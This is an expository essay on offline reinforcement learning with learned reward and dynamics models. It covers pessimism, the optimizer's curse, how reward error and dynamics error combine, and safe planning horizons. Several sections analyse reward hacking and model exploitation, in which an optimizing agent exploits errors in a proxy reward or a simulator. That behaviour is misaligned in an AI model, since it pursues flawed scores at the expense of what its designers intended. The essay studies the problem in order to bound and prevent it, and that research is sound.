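# Pessimism when both the reward model and the world model are uncertain

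## Learning a policy from a reward model and a world model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to choose a sequence of actions that change its surroundings and earn it reward. Agents have learned to play difficult games very well by practising for millions of rounds in an accurate simulator, but many problems have no such simulator. For example, a hospital cannot let an agent experiment with drug doses in intensive care, and it is hard to put a number on how good each hour of treatment was. But the hospital has records, and its clinicians can judge which of two courses of treatment is better. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to motivate an agent that learns only from records and comparisons.

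An agent can learn a policy by practising with two learned models instead of in the real environment. The world model, or dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reward model scores what happens. This training favours plans that score well, including those that do so only because of errors in a model. To counter this, a pessimistic agent judges each plan by a low estimate of its value, so that uncertainty counts against the plan.

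### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Running it produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum

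r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of the policy, V(π), is its expected return.

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is one reason the effective horizon appears in nearly every bound on error.

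An agent that knew P and r exactly could compute an optimal policy without learning from data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical method, value iteration. It starts with any guess at the value of each action in each state, and repeatedly replaces that guess with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the number of passes needed depends on the effective horizon and not on the number of states. Planning is tractable, and the difficulty comes from having only estimates of P and r to plan with.

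### Fitting the two models

Each record of past behaviour contains a state, the action someone took, and the state that followed. With few states, the probability of each next state can be estimated by counting. If an action led to recovery in 30 of 40 recorded cases, the estimated probability of recovery is 0.75. With too many states to count, one picks from a family of candidate functions, such as neural networks, the function that assigns the recorded next states the highest likelihood. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the standard guarantee for this method. The squared error of the fitted probabilities, averaged over the data, falls in proportion to 1/n for n recorded transitions, with a factor that grows only as the logarithm of the size of the family. Because the guarantee covers only the average error, the model can still be badly wrong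 in situations the records rarely contain. Jiang and Xie also note that practical deep-learning systems seldom use this loss, so the theorem describes a more idealized procedure than the one engineers run.

Rewards sometimes come with the records as numbers. Where they do not, people can supply preference labels: a labeller sees two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, connects these choices to a hidden score R:

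Pr(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two trajectories have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. A trajectory that scores 1 higher than the other is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the R that makes the recorded choices most likely.

The formula depends only on differences in score, so labels cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Chen and colleagues explain this for language models, where labellers compare two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every response to that prompt does not change the likelihood. The constant doesn't affect how the responses are ranked, but it can mislead a pessimistic method, because lowering every score makes a reward model look more pessimistic even though the differences between scores stay the same.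 Chen and colleagues therefore measure a policy's reward relative to that of a fixed reference policy, which cancels the constant.

Once it has both models, the agent can train on imagined trajectories. At each step, the agent picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next state, and the reward model scores the step. When the trajectory ends, an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) defines this approach as one in which the agent has no contact with the true environment during these updates. The paper traces the approach from Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1990 design that mixed real and imagined steps, to the recent agents Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4. It also notes that this line of work treats the dynamics model and the reward predictor as one coupled object and tunes it by experiment. "World model" therefore often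 means both models together. Using the term only for the model that predicts the next state keeps the two sources of error separate.

There is good reason to treat the two models' uncertainties separately, because the models often learn from different data. In Pace and colleagues' method, the transitions come from recorded trajectories without rewards, and the labels come from people who answer queries afterwards, in one variant about trajectories generated by the dynamics model. The two datasets can therefore differ in size and coverage. Pace and colleagues' bound on the final policy's loss has one term that shrinks with more recorded transitions and another that shrinks with more labels.

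### Offline data and coverage

Offline data are a fixed record of behaviour, and the agent cannot collect more by trying other actions. The goal is usually to learn a better policy than the one that produced the data, and that policy will visit different states in different proportions. Coverage describes how well the data include the states and actions that a given policy would visit.

The concentrability coefficient measures how well the data cover a policy. For each state-action pair, the share of (discounted) time the policy would spend there is divided by that pair's share of the data, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. A policy that would spend 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data has a coefficient of at least 10. A coefficient of 1 means the data match the policy's own behaviour, in which case imitation may suffice. The coefficient is infinite if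 the policy would visit any pair that is missing from the data.

Earlier guarantees required a bounded coefficient for every policy under consideration. Jiang and Xie illustrate how strict this can be with a decision tree that has two actions at each step and in which every path is a policy. For any dataset, some path has a coefficient at least as large as the number of paths, which is over a million for 20 steps. Covering one good policy is a much weaker requirement, and for many real datasets it is the only realistic one.

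### The argument for pessimism

Data that cover one good policy are not enough for an agent that acts on its estimates without accounting for their uncertainty. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-option problem that has no dynamics. The options have mean rewards of 1 and 0, and each observed reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. All but one of the samples come from the first option, so the data cover the best option almost perfectly. Yet an agent that picks the option with the higher observed average has an expected loss of at least 0.075, however large the dataset grows (the exact figure approaches about 0.16). The loss comes entirely from the second option, whose single observed reward sometimes exceeds the first option's average.

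Subtracting from each average a margin that shrinks with the number of observations fixes the problem. Chen and colleagues use √(2 log(4A/δ)/N), where A is the number of options, N is the number of observations of the given option and δ is the allowed failure probability. With δ = 0.05, the margin is about 3.2 for the option seen once and 0.03 for an option seen ten thousand times. The lone draw now wins only if it exceeds 4, which happens in fewer than one dataset in ten thousand. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced this rule with a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the best option, and barely on how many other options there are or how well the data cover them.

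Agents that can collect new data do well with optimism rather than pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they inflate their estimates where they are uncertain, explore there, and learn from the results. An offline agent can't explore, so nothing corrects an inflated estimate before the agent acts on it.

The argument extends to any set of policies, and it is short. Let L(π) be an estimate that never exceeds the true value V(π). Let c be the policy the agent chooses, the one with the highest L, and let g be a good policy to compare it with. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) splits the loss into three parts:

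V(g) − V(c) = [V(g) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L(c)] + [L(c) − V(c)].

The second bracket cannot be positive, because c has the highest L. Nor can the third, because L never exceeds V. What remains is

V(g) − V(c) ≤ V(g) − L(g),

the amount by which the agent underestimates the good policy. Errors about all other policies have dropped out. Jiang and Xie point out that g need not be the optimal policy: if the data miss the optimum, the bound still holds against the best policy they do cover. Nor does the objective have to be an average. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) derives the same kind of bound for a broad class of risk measures.

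The argument requires L to be tight only for g, but valid for every policy the agent might choose. If L exceeds the true value of even one policy, the agent may choose that policy, and then the third bracket is positive and the bound fails. Validity is harder to achieve with two learned models, because L has to stay below the true value under any combination of errors in the reward model and the dynamics model. Methods differ mainly in how they try to build such an L, for instance by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward or by planning against the worst models that still fit the data.

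The derivation bounds the loss of a pessimistic agent but does not show that other agents must do worse. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that optimism may do better when good actions are rare in the data, since those are then the uncertain ones. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) expresses doubt that pessimism plays a special role in offline optimization generally, but credits it with the kind of guarantee derived above, which depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

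The designer must also choose whether to be pessimistic about reward or about regret. Suppose option A's reward is between 0.4 and 0.5, and option B's is between 0.3 and 1. A has the better worst-case reward. But choosing A could forgo up to 0.6, while choosing B could forgo at most 0.2, so an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret chooses B. Jiang and Xie treat this as a design decision, and I think that is right because the data don't determine which criterion to use.

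### When only one model is uncertain

Most theory of offline reinforcement learning leaves out the problem of learning the reward. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function, and so do Jiang and Xie when they analyse dynamics models, on the ground that learning it "only involves a standard regression". Then only the dynamics are uncertain, and L has to guard against wrong transitions but not wrong rewards. The assumption matters little when each recorded transition carries a numerical reward, because both models then learn from the same data and share the same coverage. When the reward is learned from preference labels on a separate set of trajectories, coverage can differ between the two models, so Pace and colleagues need one coverage measure for transitions and another for the reward.

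In single-turn training of language models, by contrast, all the uncertainty is in the reward model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats this training as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. There is no later state to predict. Even if each token is treated as a separate action, the next state is just the text so far plus that token. Xiong and colleagues apply pessimism to the reward model and also penalize the policy for moving far from the original model.

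Coverage is no easier in this setting. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, and Xiong and colleagues argue that the standard methods would need preference data covering the whole space of prompts and responses to reach the best policy. The simplification also applies only within a single turn, because a model that has to anticipate a user's reply or a software tool's output faces unknown dynamics again.

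### A running example

An example with two plans can include both uncertainties. Each plan has probability p of reaching its goal and earns reward r only if it does, so its value is p times r. The dynamics model estimates p, and the reward model estimates r. The risky plan truly has p = 0.5 and r = 0.5, but the models estimate both at 0.8. The safe plan has p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, and the models estimate both correctly.

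## How optimization finds errors in either model

The models in the two-plan example estimate the risky plan's value as 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the safe plan's as 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An agent that relies on these estimates picks the risky plan, whose true value is only 0.25. With two plans, this could be bad luck, but an agent that searches through thousands will almost always find some that its models overrate.

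### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, so that each plan's estimate is right on average. Suppose three plans all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the top plan and believes its estimate will get 0.85 less than it expects, on average. With ten plans, the average shortfall is 1.54.

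Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures and gives a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative. Let e be a plan's estimate and v its true value. Let c be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan with the highest true value. Then

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first inequality holds because no plan is truly better than b, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than c. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased. So the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen plan, averages zero or more.

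With two learned models, each plan's estimate contains two errors. Take 1,000 plans of equal true value, and suppose that the reward model and the dynamics model each add a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every plan's estimated value. (Adding the errors is the simplest assumption. In the two-plan example, they multiply.) Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average of the largest of n standard normal draws: (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. For n = 1,000 it comes to about 3.24. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the total error gives the expected overestimate of the chosen plan:

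| Errors in each plan's estimated value | Standard deviation of the total | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| From one model only | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| From both models, independent | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| From both models, correlation 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| From both models, perfectly correlated | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Adding a second source of independent error raises the overestimate by less than half. Each model contributes an average of 0.23 to the total overestimate of 0.46, so the winning plan tends to be one that both models overrate somewhat. A flawless reward model would remove only 0.14, less than the 0.23 it contributes, because the search would then select more strongly for errors in the dynamics model.

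Searching through more plans makes the overestimate worse, but slowly. The largest of a million draws averages 4.87, only 50% more than the largest of a thousand. Uneven coverage can matter more. Suppose the data cover 990 of the plans well, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten plans poorly, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest estimate among the 990 will be about 0.32 too high on average, and the highest among the ten about 0.46. The agent will choose one of the ten poorly covered plans more often than not.

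Surveys of both fields describe this pattern. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say that strong optimization pushes a language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. *World Models* (2026) warns that a policy trained on imagined trajectories may adapt to flaws in the learned model instead of to the true environment.

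The calculation for 1,000 plans is close to a worst case, because real plans differ in quality and share some of their errors. When the true values of three plans are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time. (The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixes a simulation error that produced 0.22 in the original paper.) Smith and Winkler illustrate shared errors with several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is wrong, the values of all the plans shift together, and their ranking changes little. Learned models probably share errors in a similar way. A neural network that overrates one policy is likely to overrate similar policies, so a thousand similar policies give the agent far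 fewer than a thousand independent chances to go wrong.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives noisier estimates less weight. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from.

### Hacking and exploitation as reversed rankings

An overestimate does not always cost anything. If 1,000 plans really are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing the most overrated one. It loses when its models rank a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore define reward hacking in terms of rankings. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

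V₁(π) > V₁(π′) and V₂(π′) > V₂(π),

where V₁ and V₂ are the values that each reward function assigns. In practice, one of the two is the true reward and the other is the reward model. Ties do not count as reversals.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A reward model that omits the kitchen is unhackable because, although it may score two plans equally when one is better, it never ranks the worse plan higher. A reward model that omits both the bedroom and the kitchen is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Now suppose the reward model scores every room at 1, but the rooms differ in true value. It is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3,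 the model is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) defines model exploitation in parallel with reward hacking. It holds the reward function fixed and calls two transition rules exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. (The paper uses "world model" to mean only the dynamics model.) Reward hacking and model exploitation are both cases of what the paper calls a value inversion, in which two value functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

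Errors in the two models can also reverse a ranking together when neither error would do so alone. In the two-plan example, correcting only the reward model lowers the risky plan's estimated value to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is below the safe plan's 0.45. Correcting only the dynamics model also gives 0.40. Testing each model separately, with true values for the other, would therefore show both ranking these plans correctly.

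### Why almost every imperfect model allows an inversion

A pair of models has no inversions if one value function is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if the two value functions are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that every other pair has an inversion, provided the set of policies contains an open set. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does any small neighbourhood within it, but a list of ten policies does not.

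The argument treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, each value function has a gradient, the direction in which value rises fastest. Suppose that at some policy the gradient of V₁ is (2, 1) and that of V₂ is (1, 2). The two directions are only 37 degrees apart, so most changes that improve the policy under one model also improve it under the other. But a small step in the direction (1, −1) raises V₁ and lowers V₂. A small step from the same policy in the opposite direction lowers V₁ and raises V₂, so the models rank the two resulting policies in opposite orders.

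Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. To rule this out, they must point the same way at every policy in the open set where neither is zero, and the paper proves that the two value functions are then equivalent everywhere. The proof uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. What holds for such functions on a small open set extends to the whole space. If the gradients are aligned everywhere, moving between policies of equal V₁ never changes V₂, and raising V₁ always raises V₂, so the two functions rank policies identically.

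Inversions also occur among the good policies that a competent learner might produce. The policies whose value is within some margin of the best contain an open set, however small the margin, so the theorem applies to them too. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues proved these results for reward functions in 2022. The 2026 theorem covers any two value functions, so it also covers an agent whose reward model and dynamics model are both wrong.

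### Where the two kinds of error differ

The older proof does not carry over to dynamics models because it relies on value being linear in the reward. For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of visits, so averaging two reward models averages their values. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing them alters the visits themselves, including all the later ones.

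A two-state example shows the difference between averaging dynamics models and averaging their values. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent stays there with probability q at each step. Otherwise it moves permanently to a second state that gives no reward. The value of starting in the first state is 1/(1 − γq), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this value is 10 under a dynamics model with q = 1 and about 3.6 under one with q = 0.8. The average of the two values is about 6.8, but averaging the two models gives q = 0.9 and a value of about 5.3.

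Whenever a wrong dynamics model reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward function could also have reversed it under the true dynamics, but the converse does not hold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs such a reward function by setting the reward of each state and action to the number of visits it gets from the worse policy minus the number it gets from the better one. The worse policy always scores higher under this reward. A single reversed ranking is therefore not enough to identify which model caused it.

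The reverse does not hold. In an environment where one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the state, the policy that always takes the first action is better than the policy that always takes the second. A wrong reward model can reverse this ranking, but no dynamics model can, because the states the agent reaches don't affect its reward.

The remaining difference concerns finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward function and any finite set of policies that differ in which states and actions they visit, there is another reward function that is nontrivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it. It can be found by gradually changing the first reward function towards its exact opposite and stopping at the first tie. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so at that point the ranking has changed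 but no pair has reversed. The 2026 paper adds a missing condition (the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line) but keeps the result.

The paper found no equivalent guarantee for dynamics models, and it presents this as bad news. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, one earns nothing, and the third's return is strictly between theirs under any dynamics. No pair of dynamics models meets the conditions of the guarantee, but only because the three policies rank in the same order under every dynamics model. This makes exploitation impossible, so the counterexample rules out a general theorem without showing any danger. It is an open question whether some extra conditions would guarantee safe but imperfect dynamics models on finite sets.

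### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

The theorem counts every inversion, however small. To exclude trivial ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. Two dynamics models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each does so by a margin of more than ε:

V₁(π) − V₁(π′) > ε and V₂(π′) − V₂(π) > ε.

The paper measures model error by total variation distance. For a given state and action, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then two models cannot be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than the safe horizon

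H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. A rougher rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here.

The formula follows from a bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, on how far a policy's value can differ between two models. Their bound also allows for reward error, which the safe horizon sets to zero. At each step, the two models' predictions about where the agent is keep at least a fraction 1 − δ of their remaining overlap. In the worst case, the agent earns 1 for ever under one model, while under the other it has a chance δ at each step of losing all future reward. Writing h for the effective horizon, the two values then differ by

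B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

An inversion can exceed ε under both models only if the errors in the two policies' values add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if neither error can exceed ε, so the safe horizon is the h at which B equals ε. With δ = 0.01 and h = 11, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, as required.

Long horizons require very accurate models. With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so an effective horizon of 100 requires an error of no more than about 0.0001. A fixed tolerance is a little strict for long horizons, because 1 is 9% of the largest possible value at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 100. If the tolerance stays at 9% of the maximum, a horizon of 100 requires an error of no more than about 0.001, which is still a tenth of the error allowed at a horizon of 11.

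The harder problem for models learned from offline data is that δ is the largest error over all states and actions, while the guarantee from Jiang and Xie bounds only the average error over the data. If an action never appears in the data, δ could be as high as 1, which would shrink the safe horizon to 1 + ε, or two steps when the tolerance ε is 1. The formula gives this horizon even if the agent's policy would never choose that action.

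The bound is tight, meaning that some pairs of models reach it, but ordinary pairs can be much safer. The paper compares the bound with actual inversions in a three-state problem, using a family of policies with one adjustable number. The effective horizon is 10, so the maximum value is also 10. For one pair of models with δ = 0.81, the bound allows inversions of up to 8.79, but the largest actual inversion is 0.66. Another pair has a smaller δ, 0.64, but a much larger inversion, 4.35. A third pair has a δ of 0.14 and no inversion in that family, though the bound allows 5.58. In these examples, the size of the model error is a poor guide to the harm it does. The harm also depends on whether the error favours some policies over others.

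### Whether training reaches an inversion

An inversion does no harm if training never leads to it. The definitions are symmetric, so they also count policies that are excellent in reality but score badly under the learned model. Skalse and colleagues consider these much less worrying, since an agent is unlikely to reach them by optimizing the model's score. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that later work should weight inversions by how likely they are to come up in training. They also describe an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand and found that optimizing them led to hacking in five of nine settings.

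In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often this happens across a much wider range of problems. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random transition rules, and drew a true reward function at random for each. They mixed the true reward with a second random reward function in different proportions to produce proxies of varying accuracy, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. According to the theorem, almost all of these pairs of true and proxy rewards should be hackable. But stronger optimization of the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in only 19.3% of 30,400 experiments.

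Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point given by how often it visits each state and action, and together these points fill a region with flat faces. Optimization moves through the region in the direction that the proxy favours. As long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn brings the same risk, which is why harder optimization is more dangerous and a more accurate proxy is safer.

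In the same picture, a wrong reward model points the agent in the wrong direction within the region, while a wrong dynamics model changes the region itself, so the agent may aim for a combination of visits that no policy can achieve in reality. Karwowski and colleagues tested only reward errors, with agents that knew the true transition rule, so their 19.3% doesn't measure how often training on a learned dynamics model goes wrong. Experience in robotics suggests that such failures are common. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that controllers optimized in simulation "routinely exploit discrepancies with real-world physics".

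Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy's improvement per unit of policy change is too small to rule out a fall in the true reward. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as reward could start to fall under any reward function within the limit, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The rule also needs accurate visit counts, which an agent with a learned dynamics model can only estimate.

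## Whether reward error and dynamics error add or multiply

In the two-plan example, the risky plan's estimated value is 0.64, which is 0.39 more than its true value of 0.25. The reward model's error alone would cause an overestimate of 0.15, and so would the dynamics model's. The remaining 0.09 is the product of their errors, 0.3 × 0.3, and appears only when both models are wrong. The same kind of split exists for any policy and any pair of models, and it can be derived exactly.

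### An exact account of the overestimate

Fix a policy π. Let V(s) be its true value from state s, and let V̂(s) be the value that the two learned models assign (a hat marks a learned quantity). To keep the notation short, suppose the policy always takes the same action a in a given state. Each value is then the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

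V̂(s) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′)

The sums run over all next states s′. Now subtract the first line from the second, and add and subtract γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′). This gives three terms:

V̂(s) − V(s) = [r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)] + γ Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)].

The first term is the reward error at this step. The second is the dynamics error, with each next state weighted by its learned value. The third is the original gap again, one step later and discounted, at a state that the real environment produces. Expanding the third term in the same way, over and over, leaves a sum of reward errors and weighted dynamics errors along a real trajectory. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

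V̂(π) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[reward error + γ × (dynamics error applied to V̂)].

Here E is an average over the states and actions that the policy actually visits, with later visits counting less. The identity is exact.

The risky plan has two steps and no discounting, so its errors add. At the first step, the dynamics model overestimates the probability of reaching the goal by 0.3. The learned value of the goal is 0.8, so this error contributes 0.24. At the second step, the reward model overrates the goal by 0.3, but only half of real attempts reach it, so this error contributes 0.15, for a total of 0.39.

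The 0.24 includes the interaction. It is the dynamics error of 0.3 times the learned value of the goal, 0.8, which is the true value of 0.5 plus an error of 0.3. The 0.24 therefore splits into 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the interaction, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In general, writing V̂ as V + (V̂ − V) splits the dynamics term into the dynamics error applied to the true values and a cross term, which is the dynamics error applied to the errors in value.

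Over many steps, V̂ − V includes later mistakes by both models, so this cross term also contains products of one dynamics error with another. The visit-count form of value that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses isolates the interaction between the two models. If F stands for the true visits and F̂ for the visits under the learned dynamics, then for each state and action

r̂F̂ − rF = (r̂ − r)F + r(F̂ − F) + (r̂ − r)(F̂ − F).

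The first two terms are the errors that each model would cause if the other were perfect. The third is large when the dynamics model overestimates how often the policy visits states whose rewards the reward model overestimates.

### When the cross term matters

As shown earlier, the risky plan ranks above the safe one only when both errors are present. The cross term isn't needed for this, because the safe plan is truly better by only 0.20 and the two errors separately add 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 to the risky plan's estimated value. If the safe plan were worth 0.60, the cross term would determine the ranking. The separate contributions would raise the estimate for the risky plan only to 0.55, and the cross term would add 0.09, bringing it to 0.64.

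The product of the two errors is negligible when both are small. If each model overestimates its part by 5%, the product is about 2% of the total overestimate. In the risky plan, each model overestimates its part by 60%, and the product is 23% of the total.

The direction of the errors matters as well. Suppose each model is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low about the risky plan:

| Estimated p | Estimated r | From dynamics alone | From reward alone | Cross term | Total error |
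|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | −0.21 |

If the errors are independent, the four totals average zero and the value estimate is unbiased. But the largest overestimate is nearly twice the largest underestimate. A search over many such plans picks from the top row, where the cross term adds to an already large overestimate.

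Long plans make the interaction larger, because small dynamics errors accumulate before the reward model is applied. Suppose a plan works only if 20 steps in a row succeed. Each step has a true success chance of 0.95, but the dynamics model estimates 0.99. The plan succeeds 36% of the time, while the model predicts 82%. If the goal is worth 0.5 and the reward model scores it at 0.8, the overestimate is about 0.48. Of this, 0.23 comes from the dynamics error alone, 0.11 from the reward error alone and 0.14 from the cross term, which is now larger than the reward error's own contribution.

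### The worst-case bound

The exact identity requires the true reward and dynamics, which the agent doesn't have. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, replaces the errors with upper limits. Let ρ be the largest reward error over all states and actions, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the learned and true next-state probabilities, as in the formula for the safe horizon. If all rewards, true and learned, lie between 0 and 1, then V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Moving a fraction δ of the probability can therefore change the expected value of the next state by at most δ/(1 − γ). Putting both limits into the identity gives

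|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 100ρ + 9,900δ. A reward error of 0.01 can shift the value by 1, and a dynamics error of 0.01 can shift it by 99. Their sum, 100, is the largest value any policy can have, so the bound rules nothing out. The dynamics term has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong transition can affect every later reward, while a wrong reward affects only the one at that step.

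The bound contains no product of ρ and δ because the derivation replaced V̂ with its highest possible value, which already covers anything the reward model could predict about later states. The second term therefore includes the cross term, and the lack of a separate product is no evidence that the errors merely add.

Lobel and Parr show where the bound is too loose. It charges for a fresh loss of probability δ at every step, so after 1/δ steps it has charged for more than all the probability there is. Their own bound, which underlies the safe horizon, follows the shrinking overlap between the two models' predictions instead. With the reward error included, it is

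1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the dynamics error in effect lowers the discount factor to 0.9801, which halves the effective horizon from 100 steps to 50. The two bounds compare as follows for a reward error of 0.01, where the maximum value is 100:

| Dynamics error δ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 |
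| 0.1 | 991 | 90.9 |

The two bounds nearly agree when the errors are small. Lobel and Parr prove that the older one is the best possible bound that is linear in the errors.

In Lobel and Parr's tight bound, the errors combine to slightly less than their sum. At δ = ρ = 0.01, the dynamics error alone allows a gap of 49.75 and the reward error alone a gap of 1, but together they allow 50.25, less than the sum of 50.75. This is because the agent can lose each reward only once. If a wrong transition has already made the agent lose all later rewards, misjudging those rewards can do no more damage. In the risky plan, the joint error exceeds the sum. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the true environment is fixed in that example, whereas each bound assumes whichever environment is worst for it.

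So far, the error has been in the value of a single policy. An agent that picks the best policy according to its models can lose twice that error, because it may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen. At δ = ρ = 0.01, twice the error again exceeds the maximum value of 100. A valid pessimistic estimate removes the loss from overrating the chosen policy.

### Dynamics that correct themselves

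When states are positions or velocities, total variation distance can reach its maximum even if the prediction error is tiny. If the environment is deterministic and the model predicts a next state that is a millimetre off, the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 1, just as it would be if the prediction were a kilometre off. Timor and colleagues therefore measure dynamics error as the largest distance d between the predicted and the real next state, and assume that nearby situations lead to similar results.

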